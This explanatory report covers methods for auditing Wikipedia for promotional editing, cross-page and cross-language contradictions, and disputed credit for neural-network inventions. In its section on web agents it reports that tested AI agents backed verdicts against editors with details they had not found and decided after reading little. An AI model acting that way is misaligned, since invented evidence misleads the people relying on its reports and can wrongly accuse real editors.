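The last row shows the detector's precision. In both columns, its recall is 90 per cent, meaning it catches 90 per cent of promotional articles. If one article in a hundred is promotional, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for at least half of the flags to be correct.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an article is promotional by 18 (90 divided by 5). If a second, independent and equally accurate test also flags the article, the probability that it is promotional rises from 15 to 77 per cent. In practice the mistakes overlap, because newcomers who write gushing prose also tend to have new accounts and edit on a single subject.

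### Detecting promotional tone

A tone detector can be trained by comparing articles that carry a maintenance notice about promotional writing with articles that don't. Because companies attract these notices more often than some other subjects, the detector may just learn to recognise companies. To avoid this, *Leveraging Wikipedia article evolution for promotional tone detection* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2022) uses seven versions of each article from its history, one with a promotional tone and six without. The subject stays the same, so the detector has to learn from what changed. De Kock and Vlachos also adapted a training method to read two versions at once, which improved accuracy for all four kinds of model they tried.

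In 2024 the Wikimedia Foundation tested whether language models could detect "peacock" language, Wikipedia's name for flattering words that don't inform, with a view to building an editing tool. It aimed for at least 70 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall. *Detecting Peacock behavior with LLMs* describes a test on 522 examples, half of which contained peacock language. The better of two language models, working from written instructions, reached 54 per cent precision and 24 per cent recall. Flagging examples at random would have given a precision of about 50 per cent.

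BERT, an older and much smaller language model, did better after fine-tuning on labelled articles, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16 per cent of the clean examples. If one article in ten had the problem, only about 22 per cent of BERT's flags would be correct.

The same BERT model missed most articles with related problems. It detected only 10 per cent of articles that editors had marked as resembling advertisements, 8 per cent of those written from a fan's point of view and 7 per cent of autobiographies. Precision stayed above 0.7 in all three categories, so the articles it flagged were usually flagged correctly, on balanced data. The low detection rates are probably the most discouraging result in the test for an auditor of promotional editing, because advertisements and autobiographies are closer to the problem than stray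 peacock words are.

In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Retrain peacock detection model for production use* (2025), the best of four later models classified 61.5 per cent of articles correctly. One model that could process longer passages caught 77 per cent of the problem articles, but its precision of 0.55 implies that it also flagged about 63 per cent of the clean ones. The foundation's engineers noted that half of the test articles were problem articles and that they expected far fewer in real use, which would lower precision.

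Language models also have trouble applying Wikipedia's neutrality policy as its editors do. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of sentences, one that an editor had marked as biased and the same editor's neutral rewrite. It asked GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium which sentences were biased. The best combination of model and instructions was right 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Giving the models the text of the policy made no significant difference.

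The models erred in different directions. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83 per cent of the sentences biased, though only half were. Mistral-Medium leaned towards "neutral", and GPT-4's errors were split about evenly between the two. All three seemed to rely on loaded words. They easily flagged a sentence that praised a character in a novel for "a brilliant demonstration", but they also flagged one that only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

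Some of these errors may be disagreements with the labels. The examples labelled neutral were whatever text an editor left after fixing one problem, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found cases where the editor kept a word like "gimmick" and the model removed it. People also find the task hard. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a sentence only 37 per cent of the time.

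These models are old. The GPT-4 version dates from January 2024, and the foundation's 2024 test used small open models that were not the best even then. Current models may do much better, but we can't tell how much from 2024 scores. Both studies tested only wording, not whether an article gave each view its due weight, which would require reading the sources.

### Tone Check

The Wikimedia Foundation built Tone Check, a tool that runs while someone is adding text to an article. If a BERT model classifies a passage as promotional or otherwise non-neutral, the tool suggests revising it before publishing, and the editor can decline. The foundation's code sets the default threshold at a score of 0.8, which keeps the suggestions fairly rare.

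The Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* (2025) covers the first two weeks of a randomised test on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias, from 8 to 22 September 2025. Among newcomers and other inexperienced editors who had the feature:

- Tone Check appeared in 125 of 1,377 published edits that added new content, or 9 per cent.
- In 57 per cent of those 125 edits, the editor dismissed at least one suggestion.
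- Editors who saw a suggestion finished 66.7 per cent of their edits, against 68.3 per cent for comparable edits in the control group.
- Other editors reversed fewer of the edits that triggered a suggestion than comparable edits in the control group. The drop was 5.3 per cent on desktop and 19 per cent on mobile.

The early numbers are small, and the foundation wanted more data before drawing firm conclusions. It also reported that when people revised the text, their edits were reverted at almost half the rate of comparable edits in the control group. The tool probably doesn't account for all of that difference, since people who accept advice about tone are likely to be more careful editors anyway.

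The 57 per cent isn't a false-positive rate either, because people also dismiss good advice, and somebody paid to promote a company has a reason to. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* (2025) set a narrower measure of false positives, the share of contributors who decline the suggestion and say it was irrelevant.

In March 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation planned to turn the feature on by default for newcomers and other inexperienced editors on the three test sites. It has since marked that step as done, but the task of extending the feature to all Wikipedias is still open. The Foundation's *AI/ML Request* lists 17 languages that the model supports and proposes collecting about 1,000 labelled samples for each additional language. Translation alone isn't enough because each Wikipedia has its own rules about biased language.

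A related feature, Revise Tone, points newcomers to existing passages that may need rewriting. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* (2026) reports that newcomers completed 38.7 per cent more of these tasks than of the usual copyediting tasks, with no drop in quality. The feature has been available to everyone on the English, Arabic, French and Portuguese Wikipedias since July 2026.

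Both features should make articles more neutral, but they weren't designed to catch promotional editors. Tone Check can even help a careless promoter avoid detection. If it flags "world-leading" before publication, the promoter can remove the phrase but keep the favourable selection of facts. This improves the article slightly but leaves less for a later tone detector to find.

### Web agents as investigators

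A tone detector reads a passage, but a web agent could in principle follow links and compare accounts before reaching a verdict, as the Wiki-PR volunteers did. Sakib and colleagues tested this with eight models on 35 Wikipedia tasks, seven in each of five categories. The agent received a ticket about a flagged edit and had to approve, flag, revert or escalate the edit. An acceptable second-best verdict earned 0.8 points.

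The study says the decisive evidence is in revision histories and related articles, but in the worked cases it is mostly in the related articles. The ticket already gives the age and record of the Krka account. The agent was meant to open the articles on Krka, the Danish drug company Lundbeck and the European Medicines Agency, and notice that Wikipedia normally names the regulator and the size of a fine. This skill is useful to test, but it is different from reconstructing a campaign from thousands of log entries.

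| Category | Average decision score |
|---|---|
| Claim that another article contradicts | 76.6% |
| False alarm | 73.6% |
| Real source cited for something it doesn't support | 63.8% |
| Conflict of interest | 45.6% |
| Coordinated editing | 10.2% |
| All Wikipedia tasks | 53.9% |

The agents visited an average of only 29.7 per cent of the required pages. Each task required three or four pages, one of which loaded automatically, so most agents decided after seeing little more than the page they started on. When given hints about where to look, they visited slightly more of the required pages, but their average decision score didn't change and five of the eight models did worse.

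The low score for coordinated editing, 10.2 per cent, may partly reflect the scoring method as well as a failure to recognise networks of accounts. The Piper Alpha ticket explicitly states that three accounts edited the page within seven hours, and the correct verdict is to flag the edits. An agent that recognised the campaign but reverted the edits may have earned nothing. The agents' reasoning in this category scored 30.9 per cent, three times as high as their decisions, which suggests that some of them understood the case but chose the wrong remedy. Each category also has only seven tasks, so a couple of odd cases could change the result a lot.

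The false-alarm tasks matter most for honest editors. In one, an editor with ten years' experience and 8,200 edits adds a sentence about a cartel fine to the article on Stora Enso, a Finnish paper company. An automatic tool flags the edit, and the agent is supposed to see that the sentence has a source and approve it.

The agents scored 73.6 per cent on edits that deserved approval, and even that may overstate their ability. They visited only a third of the required pages in these tasks, about what the starting page alone would provide, so they were mostly trusting a well-cited sentence from an established account. They might trust an equally good edit from a newcomer less. An agent that leaned towards approving everything would do well on these tasks and badly on coordinated editing, which is the pattern in the table.

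The sentence in the Stora Enso case wrongly cites European Commission case COMP/39188 from 2008 for a cartonboard cartel. That case was about bananas, and the Commission's cartonboard decision dates from 1994. An agent that knew this would have had good grounds to reject the edit, but would have lost marks for doing so.

Some agents also supported their verdicts with details they hadn't found. On the Wikipedia tasks, this happened in 14 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the model. These figures may be somewhat too high, because a true fact the model learned in training would count as fabricated if it wasn't on a page the agent visited. The models tested, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest available. Still, an accusation against a named editor needs evidence that other people can check, and an auditor should check it before passing on an agent's verdict.

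### Polished text and selective facts

Language models have made wording a weaker clue, but a promoter who pastes in a chatbot's first draft may be easier to catch than before. The Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that models asked to write from scratch produce puffery, and one found their text too positive overall.

A more careful promoter can ask a language model for a neutral rewrite. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite biased sentences, it removed 79 per cent of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' 4, but 147 crowdworkers judged its version more neutral in about 70 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4 was thus quite good at removing signs of bias, even though it was mediocre at detecting bias. Proving that a machine wrote the text wouldn't help much, since honest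 editors use the same tools.

A tone detector cannot catch selective editing. Suppose an article on a company gains three accurate sentences about its charity work, each with a newspaper citation, and loses one about a court case. No remaining sentence is false or gushing. Much of Portland's alleged work for Qatar was of this type. A search for contradictions may miss it too, because an omission doesn't contradict anything.

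The auditor has to compare the article with something outside it. One method is to list the main facts in independent coverage before reading the article, then check which ones the article includes and how prominently. Another is to look at deletions, particularly of sourced criticism, and see who made them. Both methods are slow and work only if independent coverage exists.

### Labels from editors who were caught

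Joshi and colleagues had to train their detector on accounts that investigators had already caught, which probably overrepresent the clumsier promotional editors. If investigators tend to notice accounts that make ten trivial edits and then post a finished article, those accounts will dominate the training data, and the detector will learn what investigators tend to notice as well as how promotional editors behave.

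Suppose there are 100 paid editors and volunteers have caught 40. A detector finds 90 per cent of those 40 but only 30 per cent of the other 60. Its published recall would be 90 per cent, but its true recall would be 54 per cent. The published precision could be too low, because some of the 60 uncaught editors may be in the comparison group as "ordinary" editors, and researchers would count each one the detector correctly flags as a mistake.

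Maintenance notices have the same weakness when researchers use them as labels. A better test would take accounts exposed in some other way, such as through leaked client lists or former employees, and check whether the detector had flagged them beforehand. The accounts in the Portland investigation would suit this well.

### Enthusiasts mistaken for agents

A bad detector is most likely to harm fans and newcomers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Product Analytics* cites an October 2024 analysis of new content that inexperienced editors had published on English Wikipedia. The analysis found peacock words in 56 per cent of their edits. Other editors reversed 22 per cent of the edits with such words, a rate 46.7 per cent higher than for edits without them.

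Peacock words are a fair sign that an edit needs work but very poor evidence that somebody paid for it. Even if every paid edit contained them, finding them would multiply the odds of payment by only about 1.8 (1 divided by 0.56). If 5 per cent of newcomers were paid agents, the probability that a newcomer who used such words was one would be about 9 per cent.

Behaviour and network evidence can both make volunteers look like a paid agency. At an edit-a-thon, an event where newcomers learn to write articles together, a dozen people with new accounts may spend an afternoon on related biographies. They share an internet address, edit nothing else and admire their subjects. A university class can produce the same pattern. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 against ordinary editors may still fail to tell such a group from an agency, so its comparison data should include plenty of fans, students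 and event participants.

A wrongly accused volunteer may lose their account, see years of good edits come under suspicion, or leave, and it's very hard to prove that nobody paid you. Reviewers should therefore use a score to decide what to read first, and any public accusation should rest on a specific connection that other people can check. Wikipedia forbids editors from publishing each other's private identities, so sensitive evidence has to go to the volunteers who handle such cases confidentially.

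An auditor mainly interested in what language models read often doesn't need to determine whether an editor was paid. The auditor can list slanted sentences and missing sources without naming the account that made the edits.

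## Finding pages that contradict each other

Wikipedia often covers the same event on several pages that different people wrote. A promoter who rewrites one page may leave the others alone, and the pages then disagree. An auditor can look for such disagreements without knowing anything about the editors.

A corpus-level inconsistency is a statement in a collection of texts that something else in the same collection contradicts. The formal definition comes from Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They start from an atomic fact, a short statement that makes a single point and that a reader could check on its own. For a collection C and an atomic fact f from one of its documents,

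CLID(C, f) = True if some set of documents E in C refutes f, and False otherwise.

CLID stands for corpus-level inconsistency detection. Deciding whether E refutes f is a case of natural language inference, the standard task of judging whether a text supports a statement, refutes it or does neither.

Fact-checking is similar but easier. A fact-checker normally assumes that the reference collection is consistent, so they can stop searching once they find one good passage for or against a statement. In CLID, a supporting passage is not enough, because another page may still contradict the statement. For example, Wikipedia's article on the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier stated that he was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in the article on the dukedom dated the title to 1492. Whether a fact-checker marked 1515 as correct would have depended on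 which article they found first.

E can also contain several documents that reveal a contradiction only when read together. For example, one article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second identified the sentence as a seal impression from a particular tomb, and a third dated that seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century, not the 28th.

A single contradiction is enough for "True", but proving "False" would require checking the whole encyclopedia, so in practice "consistent" means that nobody has found a contradiction.

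### How CLAIRE works

Semnani and colleagues found that people are good at judging a contradiction once they see it but slow at finding the page that contains it. They built CLAIRE, a system that searches for the evidence and leaves a person to judge it.

1. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, splits a passage into atomic facts. A sentence in the article on the Brazilian architect Oscar Niemeyer yields "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936".
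2. An agent searches Wikipedia's text, tables and infoboxes (the summary boxes beside articles) for passages that might contradict the fact. It reads the results and chooses the next search, for up to ten steps with 15 passages per search.
3. If a name is ambiguous, the agent looks up everyone it could refer to and writes a note on how they differ. The article on the gunmaker John Browning mentions a Jonathan Browning born in 1859, and another article has a gunmaker called Jonathan Browning born in 1805. They are different people, a son and his father.
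4. For an unfamiliar term, such as the tie-break rules in tennis, the agent requests a short explanation from the language model.
5. The model gives the fact an inconsistency score from 0 to 1. The instructions suggest 0.8 to 0.9 for a passage that names Phuket, instead of Bangkok, as the capital of Thailand.
6. A person reads the evidence and decides.

The agent can mix searching, clarifying and explaining in any order. For Costa, it found the article about him, which gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, so he was 34 for most of 1936.

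Clarifying names would be particularly useful for questions of credit, since inventors often have relatives in the same trade and companies named after them. The explanations are riskier because they come from the model's own weights. An auditor checking whether models have absorbed a slanted history shouldn't let a model supply the background on who invented what.

### At least 3.3 per cent

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 atomic facts at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 as possibly inconsistent, and reviewers confirmed 23, or 3.3 per cent of the sample (99 per cent confidence interval: 1.6 to 5.0 per cent).

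The 3.3 per cent figure is a lower bound because the reviewers confirmed only facts that CLAIRE had flagged, so any contradictions among the other 656 facts were not counted. CLAIRE's instructions also exclude the article that the fact came from, so it can miss a page that contradicts itself. If CLAIRE finds a share s of the contradictions, the true rate is 3.3 per cent divided by s, or 6.6 per cent if it finds half. Nobody knows s for a random sample of facts.

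The bound depends on the 23 confirmations being right. Some cases are matters of judgement, such as whether a population of 4.8 million contradicts one of 5 million. If five of the 23 were only rounding differences, the rate would fall to 2.6 per cent.

Semnani and colleagues extrapolate that the whole encyclopedia contains between 37.6 and 121.9 million inconsistent facts. Bayer's (2025) review in The Signpost, *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, takes its headline figure from the middle of that range, though "at least 38 million", from the low end, would have been safer. Editors have labelled very few of these inconsistencies. Bayer quotes the makers of WikiContradict, a test of language models, who found only about 1,200 articles with a maintenance notice about a contradiction.

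When two pages disagree about a date, both statements count as inconsistent even though one may well be correct, so the 3.3 per cent isn't an error rate either.

The same method found contradictions in two datasets that researchers built from Wikipedia to test software. In AmbigQA, 4.0 per cent of the answers conflicted with something else in Wikipedia, as did 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS. A model that gave the answer from the conflicting page to one of these AmbigQA questions would lose marks.

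### The rates by subject

Semnani and colleagues also give rates for ten subjects, from 17.7 per cent for history down to 5.6 per cent for mathematics. All are above the overall rate of 3.3 per cent, which can't be right if the subject rates and the overall rate measure the same thing. A chart in the paper's appendix explains part of the gap. Its axis shows the percentage of *potentially* inconsistent claims, so the subject rates apparently count every fact that CLAIRE flagged, including those that reviewers would have rejected.

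That doesn't fully solve the problem, because CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 facts, or 6.3 per cent, and the figures for nine of the ten subjects are above that too. If every fact belonged to one of the ten subjects, more than four-fifths of the sample would have to be about mathematics to bring the average down to 6.3 per cent. The subject figures add up to 115 per cent, so they aren't shares of a total either. Perhaps many of the sampled facts fell outside the ten subjects, or the chart comes from a different sample.

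The 17.7 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of Wikipedia's history coverage that contradicts itself. The ranking of subjects is plausible, because history involves more conflicting accounts than mathematics, but it is shaky. With about 70 facts per subject, a gap of eight percentage points would be five or six facts.

One example in the appendix is the claim that the Ottoman Empire "first developed" the use of explosive shells in naval warfare in 1640, which conflicts with records of earlier use by other navies. Someone auditing credit would want many more examples of contradicted claims about who was first.

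### WikiCollide

To test automatic detectors, Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent. They took 89,300 atomic facts from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers treat as priorities for improvement, then used a simple filter based on a language model to select 1,880 that looked suspicious. Annotators discarded about half because the extracted fact didn't faithfully reflect its paragraph. They labelled 331 of the remaining 955 (34.7 per cent) as inconsistent. Semnani and colleagues used the filter to raise this share, so the set doesn't represent Wikipedia as a whole, as Bayer warns.

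CLAIRE without human review had the best AUROC on the test half of WikiCollide, at 75.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A much simpler system that searched once and made one judgement reached 73.0 per cent. The two were almost tied on accuracy, at 69.3 and 69.0 per cent. Calling every fact consistent would have given an accuracy of 59 per cent.

The filter had already flagged every fact in the test as suspicious, so the test is probably harder than a random sample would be. But the annotators worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered. If CLAIRE missed a contradiction, they probably missed it too and labelled the fact consistent, so CLAIRE's miss would be scored as a correct answer.

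These tests used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.1, all long since overtaken. Newer models would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with them.

The systems raised false alarms when they confused people with the same name, treated a translated title as a different title, or compared facts about different years. They also sometimes flagged one person's belief as contradicting another's, and mistook a real disagreement among scholars for an error. For example, an article about a dispute over credit might include both "Meucci's supporters regard him as the inventor of the telephone" and "Bell's supporters regard him as the inventor of the telephone". Both sentences are true, and including both follows the neutrality policy.

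CLAIRE is more useful as an assistant to human editors. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article using a browser extension based on CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article using any other tools they liked, including chatbots. They found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies per hour with the extension, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. All the articles came from a pool of ten known to contain several inconsistencies, so the benefit on an ordinary page may be smaller.

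The editors complained mainly about the tool's speed, false alarms and interface design. One was annoyed every time the tool was wrong. Another pointed out that it treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive, so it flagged every American building on a list of buildings with Palladian influence. When Bayer reviewed the paper in December 2025, the extension had not yet been released.

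### Most contradictions are slips

The annotators sorted the 331 inconsistent facts in WikiCollide by type:

| Type of contradiction | Share |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Numbers that differ by more | 31.7% |
| Logical conflict | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Which person, place or organisation | 6.0% |
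| Category | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

More than half of the facts are about numbers. A dispute over who did something would most naturally fall under "which person, place or organisation", a group of about 20 facts, some of which may be about places or organisations rather than people.

The filter may have exaggerated the share of contradictions that involve numbers. At a rate of 3.3 per cent, the original 89,300 facts would have included about 2,900 inconsistent ones, but the filter kept only 1,880 facts in all, most of them consistent or badly extracted. Either the priority articles contain far fewer contradictions than the rest of Wikipedia, or the filter missed most of them. If it did miss them, it probably missed subtle contradictions more often than mismatched numbers.

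Semnani and colleagues suggest that the contradictions come from outdated information, editors who don't know what related articles contain, and simple mistakes. They don't attribute any to promotion. For example, somebody probably mistook Niemeyer's age for Costa's, since Niemeyer was born in December 1907 and turned 29 in 1936.

Some errors come from the cited source. *A Cautionary Tale about Trusting Numbers from Wikipedia*, a blog post, notes that the article on rabbits said 200 million tons of meat were produced annually from 1.2 billion animals, or more than 300 pounds per rabbit. The first figure came from a Wall Street Journal blog whose other numbers imply about 2 million tons. *A Cautionary Tale* suggests that the figure may have been mistranslated from Chinese, which counts in units of ten thousand. Both figures were in the same article, so CLAIRE's search of other articles could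 have missed the problem.

A contradiction between pages is weak evidence of promotion. Finding none does little to rule it out, because a careful promoter can edit every page that mentions the subject so that they all agree, or can leave facts out. Contradictions are still a good place to start, as long as the auditor doesn't assume bad faith.

The search should also go beyond articles' prose. *Detecting knowledge inconsistencies across text, tables, and knowledge graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) studies conflicts between Wikipedia's text, its tables and Wikidata, a companion database of structured facts. An editor who corrects an inventor's name in a paragraph can easily forget to correct the Wikidata entry.

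### Comparing language editions

Wikipedia's language editions are largely independent, and CLAIRE searched only the English one. Most tools for comparing editions look for missing facts instead of contradictions. The best known is InfoGap, which Samir, Park and colleagues presented in *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages* (2024).

InfoGap uses GPT-4 to split both articles into facts, paragraph by paragraph. A multilingual model converts each fact into a list of numbers, so that facts with similar meanings have similar numbers in any language. For each fact in one article, InfoGap retrieves the two closest candidates from related paragraphs of the other, giving a lower rank to vague facts that resemble many others. GPT-4 then decides whether the original fact follows from either candidate, with the two preceding facts as context.

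Samir and colleagues compared InfoGap's results with human judgements of 80 facts per language pair. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was between 0.78 and 0.90. The French scores are less impressive than they look, because random guessing reached about 0.6. When they ran InfoGap on about 2,700 biographies of LGBT public figures, they found that, on average, 34 per cent of the content in the Russian articles was missing from the English ones.

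InfoGap doesn't distinguish between a missing fact and a contradicted one. If the Russian article dates an invention to 1895 and the English article dates it to 1896, InfoGap labels the Russian fact as missing from the English article.

It also accepts a partial match if the most important information is present, which is a problem for questions of credit. "Bell invented the telephone" could pass as a match for "Bell and Meucci invented the telephone", and the omission of Meucci would be missed. *Where's Waldo?* (2026), a study of how models choose between languages, found that InfoGap sometimes reported a match when the English page had only part of the added information, and the researchers used direct labelling by a newer language model instead.

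Other work is less directly about credit. *WikiGap* (2025) builds on InfoGap to show readers what the English article lacks. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) defines categories of conflict between tables in different languages. *Interactions of cultures and top people of Wikipedia* (2014) ranked articles about people in 24 editions and found that each edition favours people from its own culture, but it measured prominence, not who gets credit for what.

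The clearest evidence about inventors is *After all, who invented the airplane?*, a case study by the anthropologist Guilherme Fians (2024). Fians reports that in the English article on the airplane, the Frenchman Clément Ader "attempted to fly" and the Wright brothers "invented and flew the first airplane". The French article presents Ader as the pioneer. The Portuguese article mentions the Wrights but gives more prominence to the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont, who made the first self-propelled flight without a catapult.

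These contradictions can arise without promotional editing. In a 2025 article for The Linguist, Fians explained that editors understandably cite books in the languages they know best, and those books reflect what each country teaches. Hardly any aviation book from Brazil, Portugal or Mozambique mentions Ader. National pride may also affect which story editors choose, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the available books.

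Many of these statements are also compatible. It can be true that Ader coined the word "aviation", that the Wrights made the first controlled powered flight, and that Santos-Dumont was the first to take off without a catapult. The editions mostly differ on which achievement counts as inventing the airplane.

Nobody seems to have counted how often Wikipedia's language editions credit different inventors for the same invention. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *Same question, different history*. They asked language models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages, but on Wikipedia they measured only the length of each claimant's article. An auditor could reuse their list and record whom each edition's article on the invention or discovery credits, for doing what, and whom it names first. That would mean reading at most 252 articles, which is manageable.

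Such differences may not disappear with time. In the master's thesis *Convergence of Truth Through Language Links in Historical Data*, Stöger found that casualty figures and troop numbers for historical battles rarely changed, and that gaps between languages persisted or grew. The evidence on battles is mixed, however, and a dispute over who invented something may attract more editors than an old casualty figure.

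### Extracting and sorting credit claims

An audit of who Wikipedia credits for what can keep CLAIRE's basic design but should extract only claims about credit, not all atomic facts. Each claim becomes a record with five fields: person, verb, thing, date and source. The source field records the reference the page cites and whether the page attributes the statement to someone ("according to her family").

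Suppose Wikipedia has three pages that mention the silt wheel, a fictional water filter. Edith Marlow's biography includes the sentence "Marlow built the first silt wheel in 1931." The article on the device includes the sentence "Josef Brandl built the first silt wheel in 1928 and patented it in 1929." The article on her company, Marlow Pumps, includes the sentence "Marlow was the first to sell silt wheels, in 1933."

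| Record | Page | Person | Verb | Thing | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edith Marlow | Marlow | built first | silt wheel | 1931 | Interview with Marlow, 1968 |
| B | Silt wheel | Brandl | built first | silt wheel | 1928 | Engineering journal, 1928 |
| C | Silt wheel | Brandl | patented | silt wheel | 1929 | The patent |
| D | Marlow Pumps | Marlow | sold first | silt wheel | 1933 | Newspaper, 1933 |

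The auditor then compares records about the same thing.

- A and B contradict each other, because only one person can have built the first silt wheel.
- B and D describe different kinds of credit. Brandl can have built the first one and Marlow can have sold the first one. The same goes for C and D, and even for A and C, since people can patent a device before anyone builds it.
- Marlow's biography omits Brandl, and the article on the silt wheel omits Marlow's sales.

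Two statements about credit usually contradict each other only if they include a word such as "first", "only" or "alone", or give different dates for the same act. "Newton invented calculus" and "Leibniz invented calculus" can both be true, because each man invented it independently, but a general-purpose contradiction detector might still flag them.

The verb "invented" is as vague as "founded". If a page uses it, the auditor should look in the cited source for the specific act and record that instead. If the source is equally vague, the auditor should set the pair aside as "unclear".

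Adjectives need similar care. An editor who wants to protect Marlow's claim could change it to "built the first *practical* silt wheel". This removes the contradiction with B, but readers will probably still think Marlow invented the device. The auditor should record "practical silt wheel" as the thing and check whether independent sources draw that distinction or only Marlow's side does. The distinction may be fair, as the one about the catapult arguably is for Santos-Dumont.

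Omissions are the hardest to judge, because every article leaves out most of what could be said about its subject. The auditor should decide in advance what each type of article ought to contain. An article about a device might need to name the first builder, the patent holder and the first seller, if independent sources discuss them. Marlow's biography wouldn't normally need to mention Brandl unless it says that Marlow was first.

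The sources help to settle contradictions. Here the 1928 journal is stronger evidence than an interview Marlow gave 37 years after the event, provided that the journal describes the same device. Counting pages would be a mistake, because ten pages that repeat Marlow's version and all cite the interview amount to one source. The auditor should also count disputed claims instead of contradictory pairs, because one odd sentence that conflicts with twenty pages would otherwise look like twenty problems.

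A language model can do most of the extraction and propose the pairs, but people should make the final judgement, and two of them should sort the same sample independently. InfoGap's annotators had the easier task of deciding whether a fact was present. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 for French and 0.78 for Russian. Agreement on credit will probably be lower. Real pages, such as those on neural networks, also have far more claims and vaguer verbs than the silt wheel example.

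For each contradiction, the revision histories show when the two statements appeared. If Marlow's biography credited Brandl until a single edit in 2019 replaced him, the auditor can investigate that edit. If the pages have disagreed from the start, their writers probably used different sources.

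## A worked case: who Wikipedia credits for neural-network methods

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who has directed IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, since 1995. He is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network he developed with his student Sepp Hochreiter in the 1990s. LSTM dominated much of language processing in the 2010s. Schmidhuber has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people for its main ideas, sometimes overlooking his work and sometimes that of earlier researchers. Wikipedia's articles on neural networks contradict one another on several of the points he raises.

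A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights of the connections between them. Most of the argument is about two kinds of network, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and transformers. In a GAN, one network learns to produce fakes, such as pictures of faces, that a second network classifies as real. The transformer is the design behind most current language models. Its central operation, attention, lets the model draw on other parts of a text according to their relevance.

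### Seven articles, several inventors

The wording in this table comes from 2026 versions of the articles. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how much each weight in a network contributed to an error.

| Wikipedia article | Subject | Who gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | GANs and linear transformers | Schmidhuber "introduced principles of" both |
| Generative adversarial network | GANs | Ian Goodfellow and colleagues "initially developed" the concept in 2014; the history section also describes a game between two networks that Schmidhuber published in 1991 |
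| Deep learning | GANs | Goodfellow and colleagues, "based on" Schmidhuber's principle |
| History of artificial neural networks | GANs | Goodfellow and colleagues "introduced" them, but they "can be regarded as" a case of Schmidhuber's idea |
| Attention Is All You Need | Attention | Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues "proposed" it in 2014 |
| Attention (machine learning) | A simpler form of attention | Schmidhuber's 1992 method, and also memory designs from 1961 and 1972 |
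| Transformer (deep learning) | Transformers | Google researchers, in 2017 |
| Deep learning | First working deep learning algorithm | Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in 1965 |
| History of artificial neural networks | Networks with two learned layers | Frank Rosenblatt, with Henry David Block and Bruce Knight, in 1962 |
| Deep learning | Backpropagation | Seppo Linnainmaa, in 1970; Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis "did not yet describe" it |
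| History of artificial neural networks | Backpropagation | Linnainmaa, in 1970; Werbos independently, in his 1974 thesis |

Much of the disagreement about GANs is about wording. "Can be regarded as" is a mathematical claim that anyone can check by writing out the two methods, while "based on" is a historical claim that is true only if Goodfellow's team knew Schmidhuber's idea and built on it. In the biography, the 2014 work "used" his principle, which readers could take either way.

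The verbs differ in the same way for John Hopfield, whose 1982 network became a standard model of memory. In the deep learning article, Hopfield "republished" a network that Shun'ichi Amari had described in 1972, wording that comes close to an accusation. The history article uses "popularised" instead.

Some dates appear to conflict only because they refer to different events. Some articles date LSTM to 1995, when a technical report came out, and others to 1997, when the journal paper was published.

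The articles are also less independent than they look. Four of the seven describe Schmidhuber's 1991 game in almost the same two sentences, so an auditor should count them as one account. The deep learning article's history section cites Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) at least seven times, including for Amari's 1972 network and for Linnainmaa's priority on backpropagation. He may well be right about both, but Wikipedia's agreement with him is often not independent confirmation, because he is the source.

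The history article cites the same work four times and treats it more carefully. It introduces Schmidhuber's proposal that the first neural network was linear regression, a statistical method that Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805, with the words "Schmidhuber suggests".

### Fast weights and attention

In the early 1990s Schmidhuber described a system of two networks, one slow and one fast. The slow network learns by ordinary training. As it reads a sequence, it keeps rewriting the fast network's weights, so those weights work as a short-term memory. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, argued that some recent transformers perform the same calculation.

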